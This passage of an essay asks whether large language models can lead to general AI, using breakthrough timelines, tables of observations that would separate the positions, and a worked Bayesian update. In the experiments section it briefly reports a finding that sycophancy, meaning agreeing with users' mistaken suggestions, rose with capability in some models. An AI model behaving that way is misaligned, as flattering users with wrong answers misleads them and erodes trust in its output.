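| Long written reasoning, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years |
| Convolutional networks trained by backpropagation, 1989 | 37 | 12.3 years | 37 years |
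| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | 19.7 years | 59 years |

People disagree about which row applies. LeCun accepts deep learning and rejects only LLMs, so his route needs an advance about as large as the transformer. Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, considers deep neural networks a poor basis for general AI, which would rule out AlphaZero and probably LeCun's own systems. His criteria include creativity, adapting to new situations and remembering earlier problems well enough to avoid repeating mistakes. AI has since made progress on the first two, but the third is still largely missing. If he is right about deep neural networks, the lower rows are more relevant.

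Alexander's argument also depends on the next major advance supplying what LLMs lack. If there were only an even chance of that, the 25 per cent chance within three years would fall to about 12.5 per cent. Researchers would then have to develop the idea. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but Alexander thinks a new method could progress much faster because companies already have enormous computing power. That is plausible if the method suits their chips, but less so if it runs as badly on them as capsule networks do.

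He adds that AI companies won't look hard for a replacement while LLMs keep improving. If LLMs stop improving, he expects them to try the ideas they already have and continue from there. But his other essay on extrapolation, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, contains a counterexample. The airspeed record kept rising as one kind of engine replaced another, then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for anything better. Companies have a much stronger reason to build general AI, but their existing ideas may not work however much they spend.

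The LessWrong commenter is more cautious, estimating that cheap computing and heavy investment alone justify no more than about a 25 per cent chance of general AI within ten years. The commenter thinks the existence of LLMs raises that chance, partly because a new paradigm could build on them. All of these figures rest largely on judgement. But even the cautious ones leave a real chance of general AI within ten years, so someone who thinks LLMs will fail still needs a separate argument that general AI is far away.

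### Observations that would separate the positions

The next table shows what someone holding each position should expect. "Open" means the position is compatible with either result. Someone who thinks several routes would work rejects the necessity claim in the last column.

| Possible observation | LLMs are enough | LLMs need added parts | LLMs must be replaced | LLMs are the only route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
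| Prediction loss keeps falling for two years, but abilities stall | Not expected | Open | Expected | Open |
| Models do as well on unfamiliar kinds of task as on familiar ones, without a special harness | Expected | Open | Not expected | Open |
| With fixed weights and saved notes, a model improves over six months in a job as much as a person | Expected | Not expected | Not expected | Open |
| An LLM improves that much only if its weights keep changing | Not expected | Expected | Not expected | Open |
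| RL on checkable problems also improves work that nobody can check quickly | Expected | Open | Not expected | Open |
| An LLM trained mainly on text predicts physical events as well as a system trained on video | Expected | Open | Not expected | Open |
| Stronger models give in less often to users' mistakes, without a separate control layer | Expected | Not expected by Chang | Open | Open |
| A system with no language model wins on broad tests at equal compute | Open | Open | Expected | Not expected |

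Only the last observation tests the necessity claim directly.

Comparing loss and ability is useful only if people predict the results beforehand. OpenAI hasn't named the abilities it expects from its next fall in loss, and it concedes that it may not be testing for them yet. If it can choose them afterwards, almost any result will seem to confirm its theory. OpenAI would make a more convincing case by naming ten abilities now and having outsiders prepare hard tests of them.

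A test of transfer should use tasks invented after the model has finished training. Sublime describes a weakness that such tasks can expose in a strong system: the StarCraft II system AlphaStar could play only on maps it knew, while even a weak human player has no great problem with a new map. The test should compare a model's results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks, because a high score on the unfamiliar ones alone could mean that they were easy.

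One experiment could provide both observations about jobs. A company could give the same job to a person, an LLM that keeps notes, and an LLM whose weights also change, then compare their work in week 1 and week 26. If only the LLM with changing weights kept up with the person, continual learning would look like a necessary addition. If neither LLM did, LeCun and Sutton would have a stronger case, though a better method of updating the weights might still work.

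Researchers would have to wait for results on work that nobody can check quickly. They could ask models and experts to choose between research projects or business plans, then score the choices a year or two later. This would avoid training and testing models only on problems with immediate answers.

Chang has already made such a prediction. He argues that reasoning training makes an LLM better at imitating careful thought without giving it the control that careful thought requires. He reports that sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's wrong suggestion, rose with ability in the GPT-5 series, reaching 11.4 per cent for GPT-5.1. If later, stronger models were much less sycophantic without his proposed control layer, his case for it would weaken.

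Some useful experiments are possible only inside AI companies. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge used an internal version of Claude, so outsiders can't rerun the Riemann project with Lean removed until they have access to that model.

### An illustrative update

Bayes' rule shows how much one of these observations should change someone's mind. It multiplies each position's prior probability by the chance of the observation if that position is true, then rescales the results so they add up to 100 per cent.

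Suppose that by the end of 2028 an LLM with fixed weights and saved notes improves at a job as much as a person does over six months. All the numbers here are invented to show the method.

| Position | Before | Chance of this result if the position is true | After success | After failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs are enough | 30% | 50% | 61% | 20% |
| LLMs need added parts | 40% | 20% | 33% | 42% |
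| LLMs must be replaced | 30% | 5% | 6% | 38% |

For success, multiplying each position's starting probability by the chance of success under that position gives 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 and 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015. These add up to 0.245, so the first position rises from 30 per cent to 0.15/0.245, or 61 per cent. Failure has a smaller effect because even people who think LLMs are enough gave success by that date only an even chance.

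Success would only slightly raise the probability that LLMs are the only route to general AI. Suppose that probability started at 10 per cent, and that success was equally likely whether LLMs were the only route or one of several. It would then rise to about 13 per cent, because success would make it less likely that LLMs cannot lead to general AI at all. A clear win for a rival at equal compute could lower the probability almost to zero.

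People who disagree with these numbers can substitute their own, as long as they do so before seeing the result. A model that wins new games, solves new puzzles and learns a new programming language may owe all three successes to the same improvement in reasoning, so multiplying the numbers for each success as if they were independent would make someone far too confident.

### Deciding beforehand what counts as an LLM

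These tests would settle the argument only if both sides agreed beforehand on what counts as an LLM. Otherwise, each side could reclassify any system that counted against its view. If the first general AI learned mostly from video but used a small language network to talk to people, someone who believes LLMs are necessary could call it an LLM. If it began as an LLM but later learned mostly through RL, a critic could say it no longer was one.

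Pachocki has questioned whether researchers should treat pretraining and RL as separate stages, since reasoning models build on what they learned in pretraining, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence*. On his view, a reasoning model is still an LLM. Chang agrees, but he classes all of its reasoning as fast pattern-matching, however well it performs. He would therefore need to say what result could show that such a model deliberates.

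Whether LLMs are necessary for general AI also depends on which part of an LLM is meant. If it is the transformer, a design like Google's Hope could refute the claim while still learning to predict text. If it is next-token prediction, a text diffusion model could refute it, though few people would regard that as a different route to general AI. The most interesting version of the claim is that general AI must first learn from a huge amount of human text, which Ineffable Intelligence is trying to refute.

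Both sides could therefore agree now on a rule for which systems count as LLM-based. For example, they could count a system only if its main network began by learning to predict human text, and if the system does much worse when its developers replace that stage with an equal amount of other training. The second condition would exclude a robot that uses a language network only to take orders. If the system did just as well without the text, the test would also show that the claim that general AI requires LLMs is false.
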